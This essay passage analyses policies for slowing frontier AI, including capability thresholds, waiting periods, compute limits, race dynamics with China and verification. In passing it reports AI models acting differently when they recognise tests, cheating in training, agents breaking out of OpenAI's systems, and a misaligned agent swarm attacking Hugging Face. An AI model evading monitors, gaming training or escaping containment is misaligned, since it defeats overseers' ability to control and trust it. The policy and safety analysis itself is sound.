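A concrete condition is possible in principle. For example, testers could hide 1,000 unsafe actions in the records of a model's work and require the monitoring system to find at least 990 without raising more false alarms than staff can handle. This would show that the system catches the kinds of unsafe actions the testers thought of. It would show less about new kinds, or about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often in the next range of perplexity, which would make the condition harder to verify just as it started to matter more.

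If nobody ever finds a good enough way to monitor these models, the first threshold becomes a permanent limit. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. It also published its perplexity history even though this helps competitors, but that is a small disadvantage compared with stopping at a threshold that a rival had already passed.

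In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published a few hours before OpenAI's statement, Amodei (2026) proposes a similar approach through legislation. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. In September he explained that pacing meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. A fixed compute allowance doesn't show whether either condition has been met.

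That helps to explain why he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and the safety and security requirements for passing them, and could block the training or deployment of models that are too capable for their safeguards. According to Hot Air's summary, the agency wouldn't need to show that a model presented an imminent risk. Amodei names CAISSI, an American government body for AI safety, as a candidate. Diario TI reports that, like OpenAI, he proposes no threshold values, though he welcomes perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

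An important advantage of capability thresholds over compute limits is that a developer can speed up by becoming safer. Better monitoring could earn a company permission for its next model under Amodei's plan, but wouldn't entitle it to more chips under a growth limit. The plan depends on an agency that will refuse permission when the safeguards are poor. thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release, but that this doesn't mean failing the tests has consequences.

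Thresholds also require less informative measurements than the limit on capability growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in May 2023. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually tell us which of two models is better but not by how much. A rise from 60% to 70% on a test may be a small improvement or an enormous one. A regulator can decide whether a model is above a threshold from the order alone, but she would need the size of the gap to decide whether capability has grown by more than the permitted amount this year. She would have the same problem spacing out a series of thresholds, because she wouldn't know how large each step is.

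### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, believes this is the first such proposal from the head of a frontier developer.

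Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, the waiting period is meant to stop AI from building ever better AI with no human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model. It would probably have narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety.

The delay depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it does research s times as fast as the model the company already uses. During a wait of w days, the company gets through work that the new model could have done in w/s days. The next model therefore arrives w(1 − 1/s) days late, provided that building it takes longer than the wait:

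| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Making each new AI model wait before it can help build the next is useful because it slows research only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, and slows it more as AI takes over the work. The rule also limits how often progress can compound. A 90-day wait allows at most about four successive models a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. But the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each model is than the last, so one very large step could still surprise everyone. To guard against that, a government would also need a threshold.

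Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that during Anthropic's own 14-day trial wait, safety and security work can begin as soon as the company has approved the model for internal use. Amodei admits that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require. The wait and the delay to the company's next training run are among several voluntary experiments, and Anthropic can end the wait at any time.

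*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work. This is a serious weakness, because the same project can advance both safety and capabilities. A new tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning might help a monitor catch deception and also help the next model reason better. Staff could also use the new model to work on ordinary software that the research team relies on. An embedded evaluator could check which teams had access to the model, but would still need a rule for mixed cases.

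Developers could also try to stay below the "significantly more capable" line by making many small improvements. As with pre-training review, the law would have to count the total improvement since the last model that completed a waiting period.

### Comparing the measures

The table compares the three measures on four tests.

| | Can developers know it before training? | Can outsiders measure it? | Does it track danger? | How could a developer game it? |
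|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | Yes, they plan it | Partly: large data centres are visible, but the division of compute inside a company is not | Loosely, and less well as methods improve | Shift work to model use or distillation, or relabel capability research as safety research |
| Capability thresholds | Only by forecasting, which works well for perplexity and badly for particular abilities | Yes, if they can test the model itself | Best of the three, if the tests cover the right abilities | Submit a weakened version or choose easy tests |
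| Waiting periods | The length, yes; whether the model will need a wait, only roughly | Only from inside the company | Not directly: they give people time to look for it | Make small improvements, or call capability work safety work |

Compute growth best meets the criteria that matter before a training run, while capability thresholds work best once there is a model to examine. A regulator choosing only one would have to weigh the risk of allowing a dangerous model trained on few chips, if she used compute, against the risk of learning that a model is over the threshold only after the developer has trained it, if she used capability. By then, someone could steal the model, and it may already have gained access to the internet.

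Waiting periods can't replace either measure, because they begin only after training has finished. They are meant to keep AI from improving its successors faster than people can follow, a problem the other two measures handle awkwardly.

Using compute and perplexity together would also make cheating harder. Suppose a developer reports that it used five times as much compute as last year and that its model predicts text no better. Either the run failed or somebody has tampered with the score, and a reviewer should find out which, but would need access to the developer's records to do so. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a company's models, training processes and compute allocation, under rules that protect trade secrets. A developer could still falsify both the compute records and the perplexity score, but it would have to make them consistent with each other and with the electricity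 bill.

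## What slowing down costs and what it gains

Reviews, growth limits and waiting periods all delay more capable models. People miss out on the benefits of those models during the delay, so supporters have to show that the added safety is worth more than the lost benefits.

Let V be the value at stake in a disaster, b the benefit a new system would bring in one year, and Δp the amount by which another year of waiting lowers the probability of disaster. Waiting that year pays if

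Δp × V > b

If V equals 100 years of benefit and each year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, a one-year delay gains two years of benefit (2% of 100) for the one year lost. If each year of waiting cuts the risk by only half a point, the delay gains half a year for the one year lost, and the developer should go ahead. The break-even point is a cut of one percentage point a year.

The developer has to reconsider waiting each year, and the gains probably shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. If the risk of disaster starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of what remains each year, it drops by 2 percentage points in the first year, 1.06 in the seventh and 0.96 in the eighth. On expected value, the developer should wait seven years and then build, with a 9.6% chance of disaster remaining. Building at that point would not meet the confidence standard.

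The answer is very sensitive to how much of the future V includes:

| Value at stake | Fall in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|
| 33 years of benefit (an endless benefit, discounted at 3% a year) | 3 points |
| 100 years (an endless benefit, discounted at 1% a year) | 1 point |
| 10,000 years | 0.01 points |
| 1 billion years | 0.0000001 points |

V should also include what people already have, since a disaster that killed everyone would destroy that too. Suppose advanced AI would double the value of each year of human life. Then 100 years of human life would be worth 200 years of AI's benefit, and half a percentage point would be enough.

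Waiting can itself be dangerous, for example because criminals may be able to misuse existing models. If each year of waiting adds half a point of risk, a one-year delay that would otherwise lower risk by two points lowers it by only one and a half. In work that Gan cites, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster technological development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is risky.

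Whether waiting is justified also depends on the starting risk. With 100 years of benefit at stake, someone who puts the total risk at 0.8% should never wait a year, because even perfect safety research couldn't lower it by the full percentage point needed to justify the wait. Gan collects estimates of the risk, though they answer different questions. The AI Futures Project's example has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk starts at 5%, a year's work would have to remove a fifth of it to justify the wait, but only one seventy-fifth if it starts at 75%.

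### Treatments, growth and lives

Amodei takes seriously the harm that delay could do. He wrote in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. On the most extreme assumptions, advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths and an AI disaster would kill everyone. Waiting a year would then mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If the wait lowers the risk of disaster by two percentage points, it saves an expected 160 million lives, and if it lowers the risk by half a point, it saves 40 million. The break-even point is a reduction of 0.75 points, or just under 0.4 if AI would prevent only half the yearly deaths.

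These figures give every death equal weight, but many of the people who die in a given year are old. If a cure gave everyone who would have died that year an average of 10 more years, while a disaster took 40 years from each person alive, the break-even point under the generous assumption would drop to about 0.2 percentage points.

A year's delay in training the most powerful AI systems need not delay every cure by a year. Hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for the models they have, and new drugs would need clinical trials either way. But even if progress later sped up, it would not help people who had died during the delay.

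If advanced AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would keep the world about 7% poorer than it would otherwise have been for as long as the faster growth continued.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of possible lives, yet a utilitarian should care far more about settling it safely than soon. Because settled galaxies could last for billions of years, he thought that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The bottom row of the table above shows this case, in which almost any reduction in risk justifies waiting a year.

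The argument relies on counting people who will never exist if things go wrong. Someone who cares only about people alive today has much more reason to hurry, as Bostrom recognised at the time. Without a great advance in medicine, nearly all of them will be dead within a century. If successful advanced AI would extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,000, and the only alternative were never building it, she should accept up to a 96% chance that it kills her.

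But she can also wait, and the only risk she takes by waiting a year is dying during that year. That risk is less than 0.1% for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and around 10% for an 85-year-old. The younger person should wait even for a tiny improvement in safety, whereas the older one needs an improvement of roughly 10 percentage points. The average over everyone alive is the 0.75 points calculated above. People of different ages could therefore agree about all the risks and still disagree about the pace.

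Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026. According to Gan, Bostrom judges whether to wait by comparing the safety gained with the danger of the status quo, and in his model with several phases, a later pause can be worth more than an early one.

### Economic models of the pace

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when AI progress should continue and when it should stop. He treats the risks as known. Koh and Sanguanmoo note in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) that limited use of a dangerous technology can still be the best choice under that assumption.

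A small model in the same spirit shows why. A society uses advanced AI for T years and then stops. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries about a 1% chance of killing everyone. The society chooses T to maximise

e^(−0.01T) × u(c), where c = e^(0.1T)

The first factor is the chance of survival. Consumption, c, starts at 1, and u(c) is the value of being alive with that consumption. In both rows below, a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption, but extra consumption loses its value at different rates:

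| Value of extra consumption | u(c) | Years of use | Total risk | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds as much as the last | 6 + ln c | 40 | 33% | 55 times higher |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 4.4% | 1.6 times higher |

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. At ten times, 10% growth only just makes up for a 1% risk of death. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. In the second row, they reach the ten-times threshold quickly.

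The society in this model accepts either a one in three chance of extinction or less than a one in twenty chance, depending only on how much we think extra money is worth to people who already have plenty. If AI also made people live longer, the society might accept more risk, since extra years of life needn't lose value as fast as extra consumption. However, the yearly risk is always 1%, so the society has nothing to gain by waiting for safer AI.

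In a model by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or harmful, and it can't scale back down. Waiting is useful because the company learns about the danger as time passes, as well as by scaling up. The company gains disproportionately if the technology is good, or doesn't bear the full harm if it is bad. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company wants or how it learns.

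Under these assumptions, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a hard cap on the technology's scale in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives society the best guaranteed outcome. No tax does better in the worst case. If a company stays below the cap, it is because it may learn something that makes it glad it held back. Society also gains from that caution, because the company is keener on the technology than society is. If the number of possible scales is finite, an adaptive cap is also the only worst-case-optimal rule that a regulator would still want to follow later.

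This result depends on expansion being irreversible. If the company could undo a harmful expansion, trying it out would be a low-risk way to learn. The theorem supports the general idea of a growth limit, but not a fixed rule such as "double every year", because the cap has to change with the evidence. It also doesn't specify how fast growth should be. To decide that, the regulator has to estimate how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how quickly people will learn about it, all of which are disputed. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a competitor overtakes a company that waits.

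In Gan's simulation of an AI company, a regulator wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe from each of three companies will stay below about 1.6% a month, and that no stage will be delayed by more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the final AI system's risk would be 57 times that ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve the risk 5.8 times. If the company uses all its compute for safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay.

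The company therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, Gan finds a policy that keeps them. The company spends a year doing only safety research, then follows its original development path with its larger stock of chips, putting all the spare compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% in his full-speed case, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. However, they get no service at all for the first 30 months, which is a serious problem because a real company would need someone else to pay its bills. At the full assumed productivity, the policy with the smallest loss to customers requires 7.5 months of pure safety research, and they lose about 4%.

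These figures depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which Gan himself says nobody has measured, so they aren't evidence that waiting works. He chose the productivity to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a regime of safety cases would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and he represents that regime as a 12-month pause. This implies that each month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later risk. If the risk is 10%, and we ignore any danger during the wait, a year's work lowers it by about 6 points, which easily passes the one-point test. With a tenth of that productivity, a year's work lowers it by 0.94 points, which narrowly fails.

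In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a company has to slow down to become safer. He compares taking the compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers delays no capabilities. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research was less than one percentage point better.

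The result depends largely on what happens to the chips when development finishes. If they can all go straight to serving customers, delay sacrifices a lot, and it makes sense to take the compute for safety work from customers' services. If finishing would raise those services by less than 34%, slowing capability research to free up the compute sacrifices less. This comparison matters to supporters of growth limits because moving compute to safety might achieve some of what they want without any delay. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still far too high, and anyone who starts from 75% will want both the added safety work and the limits.

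### Does time make AI safer?

Amodei claimed in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. According to the Indian Express, he would use it for better-run operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing.

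He gives no figure for "greatly". If the risk starts at 10% and two years of work halve it, it falls by 2.5 points a year, which justifies the wait when 100 years of benefit are at stake. If it starts at 1%, even eliminating it over two years doesn't justify the delay. But the harm Amodei fears is large. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

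Events in 2026 give some evidence that time helps developers fix operational problems. OpenAI reported repairing the live safeguards that outside researchers had found faulty, and it built a central stop control after the September breach. Both problems were known and had engineering solutions. But the breach came after OpenAI had delayed training in August to improve safety, so the next fault can easily go unnoticed during a short delay.

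There is much less evidence that extra time would improve alignment. Developers would need to show that a year of research makes models less likely to cheat or deceive, and that the improvement carries over to stronger models. OpenAI has found it increasingly difficult to monitor models through their written reasoning, which suggests that some safety methods become less effective as models advance.

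A developer could test the value of extra safety work fairly directly by keeping one model unchanged for six months while safety teams work on it. Before and after, outsiders would measure how often the model misbehaves and how many hidden unsafe actions the monitors catch. Fresh test cases at the end would show whether the teams had only learned to catch the old ones, and repeating the exercise on the next model would show how much of the improvement carried over to it. The results wouldn't give a probability of catastrophe, but they would be better evidence than forecasters' impressions of how useful safety research is.

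### Learning from the most capable models

OpenAI argued in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, which is a reason to think that time spent with weaker ones is worth little. Amodei agrees about earlier models, writing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment risks felt to him like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, but he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

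He is probably right about some alignment research, but other useful work doesn't need a clever model. Governments can write laws, and companies can tighten security and train evaluators. In 2023, people could also have started work on standards for embedded evaluators, which were still missing in November 2026.

OpenAI's argument is also a weaker case against pausing now than it first appears. A developer that postpones its next model can keep studying its current one, so it gives up only what researchers would have learned from the next model. That becomes a real loss once they have learned most of what they can from the current model. OpenAI was far from that point in 2026, when it didn't notice the rise in cheating in its own training records until after the July attack.

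Stronger models may also be better research assistants. This favours Bostrom's later pause, because each month of safety work might achieve more then. But the world would have a more dangerous system during that pause, and in Gan's model a 12-month pause that starts too late raises the total risk. Short waits after each new model, like the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, avoid the need to choose a single best time to pause, although they may be too short for a difficult alignment problem.

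### Anthropic's doubled pace

Amodei's company, Anthropic, was speeding up while he was calling for a slower pace. Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

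The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

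The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Still, the acceleration was more than some experts had expected. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

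Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade secrets.

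If AI progress doubles in speed, safety researchers have half as long to work between one level of capability and the next. A step that once took 18 months would take nine, and a developer would have to delay by nine months just to give its safety researchers as much time as before. Each month of delay would also postpone twice as much progress, so both the benefits and the drawbacks of waiting may be greater.

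Safety research may have sped up too, in which case safety researchers need less time. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and safety teams can use the same models. But METR measured progress on clearly specified tasks, and it is often hard to specify what a safe model would do in an unfamiliar situation. Employees' impressions are a poor guide to the speedup. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

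METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This strengthens the objection that limiting compute alone would leave the main cause in place.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. If both judgements are right, waiting at that stage would have carried fairly little danger, because the existing models posed little risk while researchers studied them. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, so the risk may not stay low for long.

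## Competition between developers and countries

A developer may believe that everyone would gain from waiting and still refuse to wait, because a competitor could use the time to overtake it. The 2023 proposals took this risk into account. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed that the most advanced developers agree to limit compute growth, and the Future of Life Institute wanted its pause to include every key developer.

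### Why each developer races

In this invented example, companies A and B each own a business worth $100 billion and compete for a new market worth another $100 billion. If both are cautious or both race, they share the new market equally. If only one races, it gets the whole market. A catastrophe would destroy everything they own. Its probability is 10% if both are cautious, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. The table gives each company's expected value in billions of dollars:

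| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A 135, B 135 | A 80, B 160 |
| A races | A 160, B 80 | A 90, B 90 |

If both are cautious, for example, each has a 90% chance of keeping $150 billion, which is worth $135 billion.

A gets $25 billion more by racing than by being cautious if B is cautious, and $10 billion more if B races. The same is true for B, so both race. They end up with $90 billion each and a 40% chance of catastrophe, although both would prefer the $135 billion each and 10% chance they would have if both were cautious.

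Now suppose they agree to be cautious and let each other inspect their work. If A secretly races and B finds out in time, B races too, and A gets $90 billion. If B doesn't find out, A gets $160 billion. When the chance of discovery exceeds 36%, A does worse on average by racing secretly than by being cautious, so the inspections can be far from perfect. But a company that expects its rival to race despite the agreement still does best by racing.

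A law can remove that problem by fining any company that races. If the fine is more than $25 billion, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does. But the law has to cover everyone able to compete, or a third company could race and take the market.

In the example, the race would stop without any law if a catastrophe would cost each company $400 billion besides the new market, instead of $100 billion. Caution would then be worth more than racing whatever the rival did ($405 billion against $400 billion if the rival is cautious, and $320 billion against $270 billion if it races). A developer that believed racing could kill everyone, including its own staff, would have far more than $100 billion to lose. If it races anyway, it may doubt the danger or care mostly about its own profits. It may also believe that a less careful company would otherwise lead, in which case racing might lower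 the risk. Developers most often give this last reason, which the table leaves out.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the table's terms, Anthropic declined to be the cautious company while another raced. The change did not halt any work, and it gave competitors no new restraint to match.

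Employees also addressed the question in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but it can't stop a training run or bind their employers. Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of his proposal within hours.

Three pauses that year stopped work. In August, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, Help Net Security reported. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, and many tasks involving its Astra models had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Its statement of 30 November does not give the length of that pause.

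Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reported that the company will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse.

The public mostly has to take the companies' word for all this. OpenAI signed up its four outside evaluators only in November, and METR's stay at Anthropic ended in October, before Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Accenture may be able to confirm the delay, but competitors have some reason to doubt a firm that earns so much from Anthropic.

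Only part of what rivals did while OpenAI paused is publicly visible. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace during those months. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September, but by then Google had probably trained much of what it released, so the releases are weak evidence about whether it has slowed down since.

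The most formal commitment of the year required nobody to slow down. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks whether those controls work.
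- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies choose their own auditors and don't have to publish the reports. The accord sets no standard for what an auditor must test or what the board must do about a serious finding. It may be most useful as a draft for something stronger, since the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law.

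### How long a developer can slow down alone

The pauses show that a developer can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

Amodei called a longer pause of six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese companies is seldom more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a full six-week stop uses up almost half of that lead. Against a Chinese rival six to 12 months behind, it uses up between an eighth and a quarter. Anthropic is losing less than this because its smaller-scale research continues.

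The pauses also benefited the companies directly. OpenAI was repairing systems that its own agents had broken out of, and Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News. A company might do such work even if it cared only about its own security. There is less evidence that a developer would wait when all the benefit goes to other people.

Some safety measures delay a developer and also permanently increase its compute needs. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. A rival can use that compute for other work for as long as it skips the monitoring.

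The leaders of both companies want more than unilateral steps but disagree about what should come next. Pachocki expects and hopes for a voluntary slowdown, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. OpenAI plans to develop voluntary standards with other developers now, with or without government support. It complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable rules. Shared standards would help only if someone checked that companies met them. Amodei thinks only a law can bind companies that don't want to cooperate. The two-company example supports him on that point, since voluntary standards leave the reward for racing in place.

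### The lead over China

An American law would not bind developers in China. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses to work on safety, it could find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth considers moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes both men and rejects the idea of a race that America must win at all costs. It also reports that some senior Democrats and Republicans in Congress talk about China in much the same way as Vance and Hegseth.

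Amodei opposes a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most advanced AI first. He therefore supports pacing AI development while strictly controlling exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic attributes the democracies' large lead in compute to those controls and to American and allied innovation. A larger lead gives American developers more time to be careful.

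Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated about a year ago that America had ten times as much compute as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Given that lead, it argued that the effect of safety rules would be too small to matter.

That argument is convincing for rules that delay developers only slightly, but much less so for a growth limit. If compute grows fivefold a year, giving up 10% of it for safety sets American developers back by about 24 days. But if they accept a twofold yearly limit while China's compute keeps growing fivefold, a tenfold lead would disappear in two and a half years. Chinese growth may well be slower, especially with export controls, but supporters of a purely American limit have to show that it is.

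The same blog argues that China is mostly competing to put AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner, and that its government accepts being a year or two behind on models while it tries to catch up in chip production. If so, the speed of American training runs matters less to the outcome than how quickly each country uses the models it has. But a government's priorities can change, particularly if it sees a much more capable model and decides that being at the frontier matters after all.

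### Catching a leader that stops

A leader that stops training may stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because followers make some of their progress by copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. After the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, until it advances only through its own, slower research.

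Let u be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the time it needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Share of progress the follower copies | Time to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
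| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

The table compares different followers that are all six months behind. Any one of them would progress more slowly if it copied less, so better security at the leading companies would lengthen the time it needs to catch up. Export controls can also lengthen that time by slowing the follower's own research. In Gan's fuller model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

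Those results support Amodei's pairing of pacing with chip controls. But Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told reporters that restrictions on sales haven't slowed China's advances (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Huang wants to sell more chips to China, but he may still be right. The 12-month figure is also less certain than it looks, because Gan set the model to match the AI Futures Project's judgement of the catch-up time, and nobody has measured how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying.

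How a country slows down also affects the risk. In Gan's model, capping the monthly risk from the leader's AI makes the leader safer but raises the risk for the world. This is because the cap delays the leader mainly near the end, when a racing follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

In the model, the chance of global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses early for 12 months and does safety research, and 27% if both pause. An agreement therefore seems to add little to a 12-month pause, but it would allow a longer one. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, while a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%.

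All these figures assume that the first country to finish developing top AI can then end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. In that case, safety depends on how carefully both countries finish, which an agreement that ends with the pause doesn't cover.

### Talks between governments

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed a slowdown in September. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The export controls that give American companies time to slow down also make this accusation more believable in Beijing, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

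After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. Neither step limits what anyone may train, but the channel could still be useful practice because both sides would have to decide what counts as an incident and how much to reveal about it.

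### What inspectors can verify

Barnett agrees with the China hawks that a country slowing down alone risks falling behind. He therefore concludes that lasting restraint of almost any kind needs international verification, and that governments should prepare for it now, even if they don't yet want limits.

Barnett's main argument for hurrying is that training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. A country that deletes a dangerous model has no good way to prove that no copies remain. Inspectors can therefore do far more before such a model exists than after. Barnett thinks a government's refusal to allow inspections can be reversed, but that it would be almost impossible to reverse the release of a catastrophically dangerous model or the discovery of better training methods.

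Hardware is the easiest thing to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could prevent forbidden training in data centres they already monitor, by cutting the power if necessary, and could track new chips from the factory to a monitored building. Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of the system. High limits are easier to enforce than low ones, which is a reason to start early.

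Research is much harder to verify, because many ideas need little equipment to test at first. In Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the approach is to combine many imperfect checks. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms (a few of them are really ways to encourage compliance), and several have worked elsewhere:

- America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an agreement could place auditors in AI companies in the same way.
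- America's financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants about secret AI projects could earn similar rewards.
- Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff. Members of the treaty can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, though none has yet done so.

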